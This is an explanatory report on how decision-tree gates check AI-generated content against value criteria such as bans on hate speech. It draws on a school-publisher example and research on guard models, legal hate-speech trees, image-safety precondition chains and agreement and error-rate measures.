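# Decision-tree gates that enforce value criteria on generated content, and how they are validated

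## What a value gate is and where it sits

A value gate is a check that determines whether an AI system may produce or release a piece of content under a stated standard. The standard might forbid demeaning people for their religion, or giving children instructions for dangerous stunts. Companies put these checks around chatbots and image generators, and also call them guardrails, guards, filters or moderation layers. A gate can be a decision tree, which is a series of questions about the request or the content. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

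The example throughout is a school publisher that offers teachers and pupils an assistant for writing worksheets, stories and summaries. Its one firm rule is that the assistant must not produce content that attacks people for their race, religion or origin. In England, the Department for Education, in its product safety standards *Generative AI* (updated January 2026), expects products for learners to prevent access to harmful or inappropriate content "effectively and reliably", with the filtering built into the product.

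### From a request to finished content

When a pupil types a request, the publisher's software adds standing instructions and passes the whole text to a language model. The model builds the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this in *SentGuard* as y_t ~ p(· | x, y_<t), where the token at step t depends on the request x and every token before it. Many chat products show the words as they arrive, so a pupil can start reading an answer before the model has finished writing it.

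A gate can sit at three points along this path. Before generation, it can check only the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check in which language models compare each request with the company's policies and keep any they judge to be in violation from reaching the image generator. Blocking a request at this point avoids the computation needed to generate a response. However, the check has to predict the output from the request, and an innocent-looking request can still produce objectionable output. A check on the request can also run while the model is generating. In the Guardrails library that OpenAI offers to developers, a "preflight" stage runs before the model call and an "input" stage runs in parallel with it. Running the check in parallel reduces waiting time, but the model may already be writing when the check finishes.

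A gate can check an answer while the model is writing it. SentGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, holds each new sentence in a buffer while a second model estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the system blocks or revises the answer; otherwise it releases the sentence to the screen. The main model writes the next sentence during the check. Checking by sentence is a compromise between checking every token, which is fast but leaves only fragments to judge, and checking the full response, which provides all the context but comes too late for streamed text. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates from a partial answer how harmful the likely continuations are. This lets the system step in before any violation appears, though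 it presumably also stops some answers that would have stayed harmless.

The last position is between the finished content and the user. Here the gate can check the entire text or picture, but the user has to wait for it. OpenAI's image system checks the final image this way before showing it. A single filter can also work at either of the two later positions. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models with a filter called Guard, which sits between the user and the model. Guard can wait for the complete answer and run all its checks in one pass, or it can clear the answer sentence by sentence.

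In the rest of this report, a pre-generation check examines the request, and an output check examines the content, either while the model is writing or afterwards. A gate's position determines what evidence it has, so a buyer learns very little from being told only that a product "has moderation". *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that every deployment specify whether it filters prompts, responses or both, which risk categories are switched on, what score triggers a block and what the user gets instead. Large systems tend to use gates at several positions at once.

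### Criterion, gate, checkpoint and tree

A value criterion is a stated standard that content must meet. The publisher's rule is short. OpenAI (2025) published a fuller one in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It bars hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanizes, but allows references to such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, provided that they do not endorse it. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, but the blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. To enforce a criterion, somebody has to turn it into questions that a person or a program can answer.

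A gate is a check whose result determines whether the system makes or releases content, changes it, escalates it to a person or a stronger model, or blocks it. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, define an automated decision gate as the point in a program where a model must choose from a short list of permitted answers and the program acts on the choice without human review. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, use a simpler mathematical definition, in which a guard is a function F(u, w) that takes a prompt u and an output w and returns 1 to block the output or 0 to pass it.

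A checkpoint is one question inside a gate. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) uses the word in this sense for a system that converts operators' requests into strategies and tests them in simulation. The system has seven checkpoints, from a check on the original input to a review by a person, and not every request goes through all of them. A simple query can end once the system has confirmed its meaning, while a request to verify a strategy continues to the simulation. This branching makes the questions a decision tree rather than a checklist. A question is only a measurement if its answer doesn't change what the system does, and the paper cautions that a failure recorded at a checkpoint does not necessarily mean that the system blocked anything at the time.

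Here, "checkpoint" always means a question. In machine learning, the word more commonly means a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Rafe and Das use it that way when they report testing eight checkpoints from six model families.

A checkpoint can get its answer from a rule-based check, whose logic people wrote down, such as a word list or a condition that combines several facts about a message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that rules work well for clear-cut cases like keyword matches but can perform poorly on satire, coded language and fine policy boundaries. A checkpoint can also use a learned classifier, a model trained on examples labelled as violating or acceptable, which returns a score for new content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy and has to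 infer what separates violating from acceptable content from thousands of such examples.

### What a gate is not

Developers can train a model to hold a value by adjusting its weights until it tends to turn down a hateful request, for example, without any separate check. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and also adds layers that inspect inputs and outputs. A user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which of these produced it, but the difference matters to the people who maintain the product. They can inspect, log and replace a gate without touching the model, whereas a trained tendency lies somewhere in the weights and changes only with more training. Training also leaves gaps. When OpenAI released its reorganised Model Spec, it acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

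Constrained decoding forces output into a fixed format by restricting the model at each step to tokens that keep the text valid under a schema. A developer can use it to guarantee that every answer contains, say, a field called "violates" with the value true or false. Rafe and Das stress that this guarantee covers only the form. The field can be perfectly formed and still wrong, and the guarantee does not supply a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the answer is right. Gates often rely on fixed formats because the surrounding program must be able to parse the answer, but something else has to judge whether the content is hateful.

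Moderation after publication limits the spread of content that people may already have seen, whereas a gate acts before anyone sees it. The usual moderation tools are review queues, where staff look at suspect posts, and downranking, which makes a post less visible. A publisher whose pupils can share their creations may well need both a gate and moderation, because in the UK the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to generative AI services that let users share content with one another.

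### Right and wrong verdicts

Suppose the publisher tests a gate on 1,000 pieces of content that its reviewers judged acceptable and 50 that they judged violating. These counts are invented. Each piece falls into one of four cells.

| | Gate passes it | Gate stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | Right pass (970) | False positive (30) |
| Violating content | False negative (5) | Right stop (45) |

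The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the gate stops:

false positives / (false positives + right passes) = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

The false-negative rate is the share of violating content that it lets through:

false negatives / (false negatives + right stops) = 5 / 50 = 10%

A gate can easily avoid all false negatives by blocking everything, or all false positives by passing everything. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A real gate may also rewrite an answer or send it to a person. The table has no separate cells for these cases, so whoever runs the test has to decide where they belong.

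Published error rates often use different denominators from those defined here. OpenAI tested its newest image system with prompts it had designed to elicit violating images. In the hate category, for the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 87.7% of the prompts led to a safe image, the system blocked 11.9%, and 0.36% produced a violating image that reached the user. That last figure is a share of all the prompts. As a share of the cases OpenAI counted as unsafe, it is 0.36 / (11.9 + 0.36), or about 3%, which is closer to a false-negative rate as defined here. The test can't provide a false-positive rate because it included no ordinary requests that the system should have granted.

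A gate's error rates also depend on where it sits and what counts as one item, even when the model inside it stays the same. Yu and colleagues count a safe response as a streaming false positive if the guard flags it at any point, so a long answer offers many chances for a mistake. When the open guard model WildGuard-7B judged complete responses on their benchmark, it scored 95.4% on F1, a measure that combines catching violations with avoiding false alarms. When it judged the growing text sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe responses at least once.

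### Three requests to the school publisher

The publisher's assistant receives three requests. A pupil wants a joke that demeans immigrants from a particular country. A history teacher wants a speech by a segregationist politician for a lesson on the American civil rights movement. Another teacher wants a summary of a news report that quotes a racial slur.

The joke is an easy case because its whole purpose is to demean people for their origin, and that purpose is explicit in the request. A gate at any of the three positions has enough information to block it.

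The speech is hard to judge because it attacks people for their race, which is also why it belongs in the lesson. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec compares two answers to a similar request, in which a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of the harm. OpenAI approves the answer that labels the hateful sentence as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes, and rejects the one that presents it only as a common slogan of the 1930s. A word list would treat the two answers alike because both contain the same sentence. In the teacher's case, the critical framing may be in a lesson plan that the gate has no access to, rather than in the output, and a pupil who copies the speech leaves that framing behind. Before generation, the only evidence of a lesson is the teacher's word. It is also unclear whether the teacher wants a historical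 text or a new speech in the politician's manner, which would mean composing new racist rhetoric.

In the news summary, the offensive word comes from the source, not the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, models should comply with limited requests to summarize or otherwise transform material the user has directly provided, even if the result would ordinarily be off limits, on the reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little extra power to do harm. This covers a report the teacher pastes into the chat but not one the teacher only links to. The reasoning fits a school poorly, because the teacher has the report but the thirty children who will read the summary do not. If the report is about a public figure's use of the slur, omitting the word may obscure what happened, but printing it exposes the class to it. The Department for Education expects filtering to adjust to age and be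 sensitive to context, and here those two expectations can conflict.

The publisher's rule forbids content that "attacks people". As written, it leaves open whether quoting an attack counts as making one.

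## Turning a value into questions that can be answered

The publisher's rule against attacking people for their race, religion or origin has at least two conditions. The content must contain an attack, and the attack must target people for one of those three characteristics. Both conditions are necessary, so content that fails either one doesn't violate the rule. A sufficient condition settles a question by itself. A slur might be sufficient to count as an attack, and so might a call for violence, although neither is necessary. An exception allows content that meets the conditions, such as a history worksheet that quotes a racist speech to criticize it.

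### Four questions for the publisher

Written out as questions, the rule could look like this:

1. Target: does the content refer to people by their race, religion or origin, either as a group or as an individual singled out for belonging to one? If not, it passes.
2. Attack: does it contain a slur for these people, demean or dehumanize them, or call for hatred or violence against them? If not, it passes.
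3. Endorsement or quotation: does the content only report somebody else's attack, without agreeing with it? If not, the gate stops it.
4. Purpose: does the content show that it reports the attack for teaching, criticism or news? If so, it passes. If not, the gate stops it. If the answer is unclear, a person decides.

The joke about immigrants attacks people for their origin and quotes nobody, so the gate stops it at the third question. The news summary passes if it attributes the slur to whoever used it and explains what happened. A genuine speech by the segregationist politician counts as quotation, but if the output contains only the speech, nothing in it shows a purpose and the case goes to a person. A newly written speech in the politician's manner is harder, because nobody ever gave it. Treating it as quotation would let a pupil get new racist rhetoric by naming a dead politician, but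 not doing so would prevent a teacher from getting a short imitation for the class to analyze. The list needs another line for fiction, and the publisher has to decide what it should say.

Each question also involves choices about scope. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) sorts them under five headings: which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups count too, whether it matters who is speaking, what links the abuse to the group, and what the words could lead to. A team can set each one separately to suit its task. For example, it can include dominant groups, exclude them, or include them only for the worst cases, such as calls for violence. To illustrate the link to the group, the paper uses "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for the group would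 supply the link.

Their worked example turns Dutch criminal law into a list of questions with exits, much like the one above. Under that law, an insult to a group counts if it concerns race or religion, but not if it concerns gender. Annotators also note whether the speaker is a politician or an artist at work, but this doesn't change the label because judges must weigh it. A publisher would probably draw some of these lines elsewhere, since an insult that no prosecutor would pursue may still be unacceptable in a worksheet for ten-year-olds. But Dutch law also protects the members of a religion while leaving ample room to criticize the religion itself, and a publisher of religious education materials needs the same distinction. The distinction doesn't always work. Khurana and colleagues point to the hashtag #BanIslam, which names a religion but can clearly harm Muslims.

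### A hate speech law as a tree

Laws already consist largely of conditions, which makes them good material for testing this kind of breakdown. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, turned an EU Framework Decision of 2008 into a decision tree. The law obliges member states to punish anyone who publicly incites violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. In simplified form, the tree is:

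punishable = protected target AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

To assess the target, annotators decide whether a post refers to a group, or to an individual as a member of one, and whether one of the listed characteristics defines that group. "Foreigners" and "refugees" are too general to qualify. The EU law leaves the exact meaning of incitement to national courts, so the team borrowed definitions from German case law. Under those definitions, inciting hatred must go beyond rejection or contempt, and the speaker must intend to create or intensify a hostile attitude. The team left out an optional condition, such as a disturbance of public order, that only a few countries use.

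The first test of the method used 156 posts in German, with public prosecutors as the expert judges. The posts were invented because prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every real post they found punishable. The prosecutors applied section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which implements the EU law, and relied on their training rather than the tree. In one condition, laypeople read the section and judged each post as a whole. In another, laypeople answered the separate questions, and their answers automatically determined the verdict. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another, while the laypeople who judged whole posts agreed very little. Laypeople who used the questions were more consistent and came closer to the prosecutors' verdicts.

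The team then adapted the questions to the EU law, and two paid laypeople labelled 1,000 posts, most of them real. A lawyer labelled 101 of the posts with the same questions. To measure agreement, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each flag 10 posts out of 100. They would agree on 82% of the posts by chance, mostly because both leave most posts unflagged. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or .44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

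| Question | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | .53 | .52 | .70 |
| Any targeting conduct | .56 | .69 | .52 |
| Inciting violence | .56 | .64 | .74 |
| Inciting hatred | .11 | .39 | .00 |
| Punishable | .33 | .43 | .37 |

Agreement was reasonable on the target and the conduct, at .52 to .70, but only .33 to .43 on whether a post was punishable. This result is less encouraging than the earlier trial's, and it comes from different posts and a different law.

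### From human answers to model answers

Zufall and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labelled posts. One classifier predicted directly whether a post was punishable. In a second approach, separate models predicted the target and the conduct, and the tree combined their answers. Of the posts the direct classifier flagged, 69% were punishable (its precision), and it found 28% of all the punishable posts (its recall). The separate models combined with the tree had a precision of 41% and a recall of 43%.

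Only 40 posts in the whole set were punishable. The direct model flagged roughly 16 posts, 11 of them correctly, while the tree version flagged roughly 42, 17 of them correctly. The tree therefore found six more punishable posts but raised about twenty more false alarms. On F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the two are practically level at .39 and .42. The tree's main advantage is that a developer can see from its sub-models' scores which examples to collect next, which the direct model's single score of .39 does not show. The sub-model for groups scored .83 and the one for inciting violence .72, but the one for inciting hatred, which had only 14 examples to learn from, scored .11.

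These were versions of BERT, a much older and smaller kind of language model, and they had to learn legal categories from about a thousand posts. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) found a far larger benefit with newer language models. The system uses a tree for section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code and puts each open question to a language model separately. Its precision was .80 to .86 and its recall was .82 to .89. When the models judged posts without the tree, precision was .34 to .49, meaning that more than half of the posts they flagged were legal. Von Cossel attributes this to models confusing what is offensive with what is illegal. These results call for some caution because von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group and the method is in commercial use. Each question also came with its own selection of legal material, so the tree may not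 account for all of the improvement.

Giving a model the text of the law seems to help less. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), models often failed to use the legal information in their prompts and relied instead on what they had learned in pretraining. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which covers defamation under German law, still describes current systems as only partly sensitive to the thresholds that national laws set.

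### A rule about bloody injuries, step by step

A language model can also do the splitting. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, built CLUE, a system that checks images against 14 written rules. One rule originally forbade showing people or animals with bloody injuries "that appear shocking and seem likely to cause their imminent death".

CLUE starts by making the rules more objective. A language model scores each rule out of 10 for objectivity and rewrites any that scores below 9. The injury rule scored 7, and the new version drops the word "shocking" and refers only to injuries severe enough to indicate imminent death. In a rule about people in swimwear, Wang and colleagues replaced "in a suggestive way" with a requirement that the legs be spread at more than 90 degrees, and accuracy rose from 74% to 98%.

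For each new image, a small, fast model then compares the picture with every rule and skips the rules that are barely relevant. This removed 67% of the rules while keeping 96.6% of those the images broke. The other 3.4% were removed before the system asked any questions, so it missed those violations.

The injury rule itself becomes a precondition chain, which a language model writes once and the system reuses for every image:

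[people are visible OR animals are visible] AND [the body has visible, bloody injuries] AND [the injuries seem to cause imminent death]

An image breaks the rule only if it meets every precondition. A mid-sized model judged 87.4% of the test images correctly with the chains of preconditions and 82.7% without them.

CLUE asks a model that reads both images and text whether each precondition is met, and computes a score from the probabilities of the model's next word as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). A fixed cut-off of 0.5 works badly here. One model scored below 0.5 on many images that showed fatal injuries, apparently because such scenes were rare in its training data. CLUE therefore asks the same question with the image removed and compares the two scores. If the score without the image is 0.2, CLUE accepts a "yes" only above 0.84 and a "no" only below 0.14. It would treat an image that scores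 0.4 as unresolved, whereas the fixed cut-off would give a "no".

For unresolved questions, the system can remove the main object from the picture and ask again. If the picture shows a healthy dog with blood on the floor beside it, the score should stay high after the dog is removed, which suggests that the dog's body wasn't the reason for the score. If the score instead falls by more than 0.6, CLUE counts the precondition as met. If the question is still open, the model reasons through it in writing before answering. These corrections for bias mattered most. Without them, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6%.

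With the largest model, CLUE reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 85.5% when the same model received all 14 rules in one prompt and answered yes or no. CLUE took about 102 seconds per image on four high-end graphics processors, which is too slow for a pupil waiting for a picture. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to label examples for a smaller, faster system.

### Cases that the available facts leave undecided

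Some questions can't be answered from the content alone. A photograph of a wound may be fine for first-aid training and wrong for a young child, and the picture may not show who it is for. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. It splits public policies from platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules about content, context (such as the audience) and justification (such as education or news). It also records 92 relations between the rules. One rule can switch another on, change how strict it is, override it, or leave it unchanged. In 30 of the 31 overrides, a justification overrides a content rule, which is also how the publisher's purpose question works.

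A case is undecided if a missing fact could change the outcome. Of the 2,166 cases, 1,248 (57.6%) are undecided, but Lu and colleagues included them deliberately, so the figure doesn't measure how common they are in real traffic. The table gives the best score among ten models for each task, next to the average score of two human experts. The first four rows use macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible answers so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The last row uses a plain percentage.

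| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules apply | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Tell decidable cases from undecided ones | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Give the verdict once the missing fact is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Get every version of the same case right | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Many models gave a verdict when they should have withheld one. Gemini 3.1 recognized at most 13.2% of the undecided cases in any of the three policy areas. Supplying the rules and their relations improved most models' scores, by at most 5.5 points, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Even when given the missing fact, some models leaned towards blocking. InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 99.5% of the violating cases but only 22.4% of the acceptable ones. LLaVAGuard-7B, which was trained specifically for safety judgements, had the highest score on content rules, at 83.7,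 but scored zero on recognizing overrides. Stronger models have come out since these tests, but a developer would still need to check them for these failures.

The "unclear" answer to the purpose question is useful to the publisher only if the model actually gives it. The publisher could also supply the missing fact, for instance by passing the teacher's lesson plan to the gate along with the speech.

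### Letting a language model draft the policy

Writing all these rules takes time. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do it. Their system starts from a one-sentence definition, searches the web for three rounds and turns what it finds into an organized list of rules. Two small models then judged content with the list in their prompts. Compared with the definition alone, the list raised average F1 from .752 to .792 for one model and from .810 to .831 for the other. In the hate category, F1 rose from .757 to .813 for the first model but fell from .817 to .811 for the second.

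On advertisements, the drafted rules nearly matched or slightly beat an expert policy for exploitative images. They did worse on misleading financial claims, scoring .597 compared with .877 for the expert policy, probably because those standards are specific to the company. Some of the drafted rules are strange. One, drawn from a newspaper article about sex offenders, treats a low share of words like "I" and "my" as a sign of sexual content. A publisher could use such a draft to find cases it had overlooked, but someone would have to read every line of it.

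### Does decomposition make a value enforceable?

The case for breaking a value into questions rests on four premises:

1. A gate can enforce a value only if it judges individual pieces of content consistently.
2. The parts of a value are easier to judge than the whole.
3. The parts exhaust the value, so content violates it exactly when the answers combine in the specified way.
4. People who agree on the parts agree on the verdict.

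If all four premises hold, decomposition gives a gate what it needs to enforce the value. The premise about consistency is hard to dispute, since a gate that treats the same joke differently from one day to the next isn't enforcing anything. The other three are easier to dispute.

Splitting a value into parts doesn't always make it easier to judge, because some parts are as vague as the whole. On inciting hatred, agreement among the people in Zufall and colleagues' study ranged from .00 to .39, although the category was so rare that these figures are unstable. Von Cossel notes that deciding whether a post is an attack in the legal sense can require weighing human dignity against freedom of expression, which is much of what made the original question hard. Splitting can also lower accuracy. On the bloody-injury rule, Wang and colleagues' largest model was right on 100% of images when given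 all the rules in one prompt, and on 96.3% with the chain method, although the chain method faced a stricter test because it also had to name the broken rule.

The reply is that splitting confines the difficulty to one question. A worksheet about fractions leaves the publisher's tree at the target question, so nobody has to decide what counts as hatred. Splitting also seems to help most with rules that a model wouldn't guess from general notions of harm. On a rule against images of kissing with teeth exposed, CLUE raised accuracy from 54.4% to 96.7%. The premise looks right for parts that name something observable, but doubtful for parts that require a value judgement, such as "demean".

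The parts may also fail to cover the value, since each added condition gives objectionable content another way to pass. Zufall and colleagues' tree excludes attacks on "foreigners" in general, even though posts in their collection mentioned foreigners and migrants more often than any other groups. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abuse or insults, fewer than 1% were punishable, so a school publisher that copied the legal tree would let nearly all of them through. Von Cossel discusses a post whose writer calls ethnic Germans subhuman and wants them wiped out. It meets the conditions for attack and target, but on von Cossel's reading it isn't punishable, because an attack on the majority isn't suited to disturbing the public peace.

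Making a rule easier to judge can widen this gap. The 98% accuracy on the swimwear rule is accuracy at judging an angle. The rule passes a suggestive pose at 80 degrees and rejects a gymnast doing the splits in a swimsuit. The test couldn't reveal the gap, because Wang and colleagues generated a separate set of images for each wording of the rule.

Defenders of decomposition can answer that the law is narrow on purpose and that a publisher can write a broader list, or have a program learn from labelled examples how to combine the answers. Khurana and colleagues designed their criteria to be extended in this way. But they accept that they may have missed something and that ideas of what counts as hate speech change, so there will be gaps until somebody notices them. The publisher could close these gaps with a final question, such as "does this demean people in some way not covered above?",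 but that would bring back the vague question that the list was supposed to replace.

If two people give the same answer to every question about a post, the tree has to give them the same verdict. But people can agree fairly well on each question without agreeing on all of them for the same post. Zufall and colleagues explain the low kappa for "punishable" by saying that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation. However, nobody interpreted anything at that stage, because the label followed automatically from the answers about target and conduct. The disagreement on the verdict must have come from disagreements on those separate questions.

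In an invented example of this, two people judge 100 posts. On the target question, each says yes to 50 posts and they agree on 80, which gives a kappa of .60. The same is true of the attack question, and the answers to the two questions are unrelated. Each person finds 25 posts that meet both conditions, but only 16 posts are on both lists. They agree on 82 of the 100 verdicts, when 62.5 would be expected by chance, so kappa falls to .52. Adding more questions that all need a "yes" would usually lower it further.

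The best reply is that, in the trial with the prosecutors, laypeople who answered the questions did better than those who judged posts as a whole. Separate questions also make disagreements easier to resolve. If two reviewers at the publisher reach different verdicts on the segregationist speech, the publisher can tell from their answers whether they disagree about quotation or about purpose, and rewrite that question. But it should also measure agreement on the final verdict, because high agreement on the separate questions doesn't guarantee it.

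## How the tree reaches a verdict

The publisher's four questions are about target, attack, quotation and purpose. To turn them into a decision tree, someone has to put them in order and decide what each answer leads to. An answer that leads straight to a verdict is called an exit.

| Question | Yes | No | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: does it refer to people by race, religion or origin? | Go to attack | Pass | – |
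| Attack: does it demean them or call for hatred or violence? | Go to quotation | Pass | – |
| Quotation: does it only report somebody else's attack? | Go to purpose | Stop | – |
| Purpose: does it show a teaching, critical or news purpose? | Pass | Stop | Send to a person |

If every answer is yes or no, the tree is equivalent to a Boolean rule, which is a formula built from AND, OR and NOT:

stop = target AND attack AND NOT (quotation AND purpose)

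Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The rule stops three of these combinations and passes the other 13. The tree gives the same verdicts but often needs fewer than four answers. For example, the worksheet about fractions passes after one.

The gate stops the joke about immigrants at the quotation question and passes the news summary after four "yes" answers. It sends the segregationist's real speech, printed without comment, to a person because its purpose is unclear.

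### Swapping two questions or changing an exit

Swapping the order of the target and attack questions doesn't change any verdicts, because a "no" to either means a pass. It changes only the amount of work, so the publisher can start with whichever question is easier to answer or clears more content. Other changes do affect verdicts. The table adds two more pieces of content: a new speech in the politician's manner, assuming the publisher decides that this isn't quotation, and an ordinary worksheet about how Hindu families celebrate Diwali.

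| Content | Original tree | Attack and quotation swapped | Quotation and purpose swapped | Quotation is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about immigrants | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| News summary | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine speech, no comment | Person | Person | Person | Pass |
| New speech in his manner | Stop | Stop | Person | Person |
| Diwali worksheet | Pass | Stop | Pass | Pass |

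If the attack and quotation questions are swapped, the Diwali worksheet reaches the quotation question first. It doesn't report anybody's attack, so the answer is "no" and the gate stops it, even though it contains no attack. The joke, the summary and the genuine speech get the same verdicts as before, so a publisher that tested only those three would miss the mistake.

In the last column, the questions stay in the same order, but a "yes" to the quotation question now means a pass and a "no" leads to the purpose question. The genuine speech therefore reaches the class without anyone reviewing it.

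Swapping the quotation and purpose questions changes the verdict on the new speech only because of the "cannot tell" branch. If every answer were yes or no, content that attacks people would need a "yes" to both questions to pass, in either order. But the swapped tree checks purpose first, and because the speech's purpose is unclear, it sends the speech to a person before checking whether it quotes anybody.

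The publisher can avoid this by following both branches whenever an answer is unclear. The gate would stop the new speech if it had no teaching purpose, and would also stop it if it had one, because the speech is not a quotation. Both branches end in a stop, so nobody needs to review it. For the genuine speech, one branch ends in a pass and the other in a stop, so a person has to decide. RuleSafe-VL uses the same test for undecided cases.

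### Fast-and-frugal trees

*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) defines a fast-and-frugal tree as a decision tree with m questions and m + 1 exits, one at each question and a second at the last. Apart from its "cannot tell" branch, the publisher's tree fits this definition, with four questions and five exits.

Laura Martignon and colleagues introduced these trees in 2003 as a simple way to classify cases when time and information are short. A well-known example helps doctors decide which patients with chest pain need coronary care. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) applies it to data from 89 patients. The tree sends the 33 patients with a particular change on their electrocardiogram to coronary care. Of the other 56, it sends the 29 whose main complaint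 isn't chest pain to an ordinary bed. Of the remaining 27, it sends the 17 with at least one of several other warning signs to coronary care. The 50 patients sent to coronary care included all 15 who had a heart attack, but also 35 of the 74 who hadn't had one.

Woike and colleagues also restate a result from Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike's *Categorization with limited resources* (2008). Every fast-and-frugal tree gives the same verdicts as a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. For the publisher's tree, the sum could be:

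score = 8 × (target) + 4 × (attack) + 2 × (not a quotation) + 1 × (no accepted purpose)

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the gate stops anything that scores above 12. The joke scores 15, so the gate stops it, while the news summary scores exactly 12 and passes. An insult that doesn't target people for their race, religion or origin can score at most 7. A very strong sign of hostility can't make up for the lack of such a target the way it might in an ordinary weighted score.

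Changing the exits is the same as moving the threshold. If quotation were enough for a pass, the threshold would rise from 12 to 14, and the gate would stop only content with all four marks against it. If every question had a stop exit, the threshold would be 0, and a single mark would be enough to stop content. Four questions in a fixed order allow eight patterns of exits, which correspond to the even thresholds from 0 to 14. Content that passes at one threshold also passes at every higher one, so the patterns form a scale from strict to lenient.

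Luan and colleagues reached the same conclusion through signal-detection theory, which separates how well somebody can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise an alarm. It measures the two with:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For a gate, the hit rate is the share of violating content it stops, and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stricter gate. Luan and colleagues kept the order of the chest-pain questions and changed only the exits. The value of c was 0.37 when both early exits led to an ordinary bed, −1.47 when both led to coronary care, and in between for the two mixed patterns.

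They also proved that if two trees have the same questions in the same order, the tree with the stop exit at the first question where the exits differ is at least as strict overall, whatever comes later. For example, a five-question tree with a stop exit followed by three pass exits is at least as strict as one with a pass exit followed by three stop exits. A publisher that wants a more lenient gate should therefore look first at its earliest stop exit.

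In simulations with three questions of varying quality, trees generally had the highest d′ when the most informative question came first. Averaged over 6,006 conditions, the fast-and-frugal trees had a d′ of 1.94 and used 1.75 questions per case. An ideal statistical model reached 2.37, but it used all three questions and was given the exact reliability of each. When the models had to learn the reliabilities from examples, the ideal model didn't overtake the trees until it had 200 cases. That is encouraging for an organization with few labelled examples, although the simulations assumed normally distributed evidence.

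These results apply to questions that are clues to a separate fact, such as whether a patient has had a heart attack, whereas the publisher's questions define the violation. Swapping the attack and quotation questions created a different rule, under which the Diwali worksheet is a violation, so the publisher can't use d′ to decide which order is right. The publisher has to decide what the rule means first, and can then choose the most efficient order that preserves that meaning.

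### Learning the combining rule from examples

People wrote the publisher's combining rule, based on what they think the value requires. An algorithm can instead learn one from posts that people have already labelled. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, took this approach. They drew ten yes-or-no questions from the definitions of international organizations and the policies of social media platforms:

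1. Does the text target people for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory or hostile towards them?
3. Does it use a slur?
4. Does it dehumanize or vilify them?
5. Does it blame them for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm?
8. Does it incite or endorse violence?
9. Does the speaker endorse the message, rather than quote or satirize it?
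10. Would members of the group reasonably feel attacked?

A language model answers each question in a separate call, so that a strong answer to one doesn't influence the others. Each prompt explains the question's scope and gives a few examples, and the model writes a short justification before its answer. The prompts don't ask whether the text is hate speech. If the model refuses to answer or ignores the format, the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and takes the more likely one, so the system has no "cannot tell" branch.

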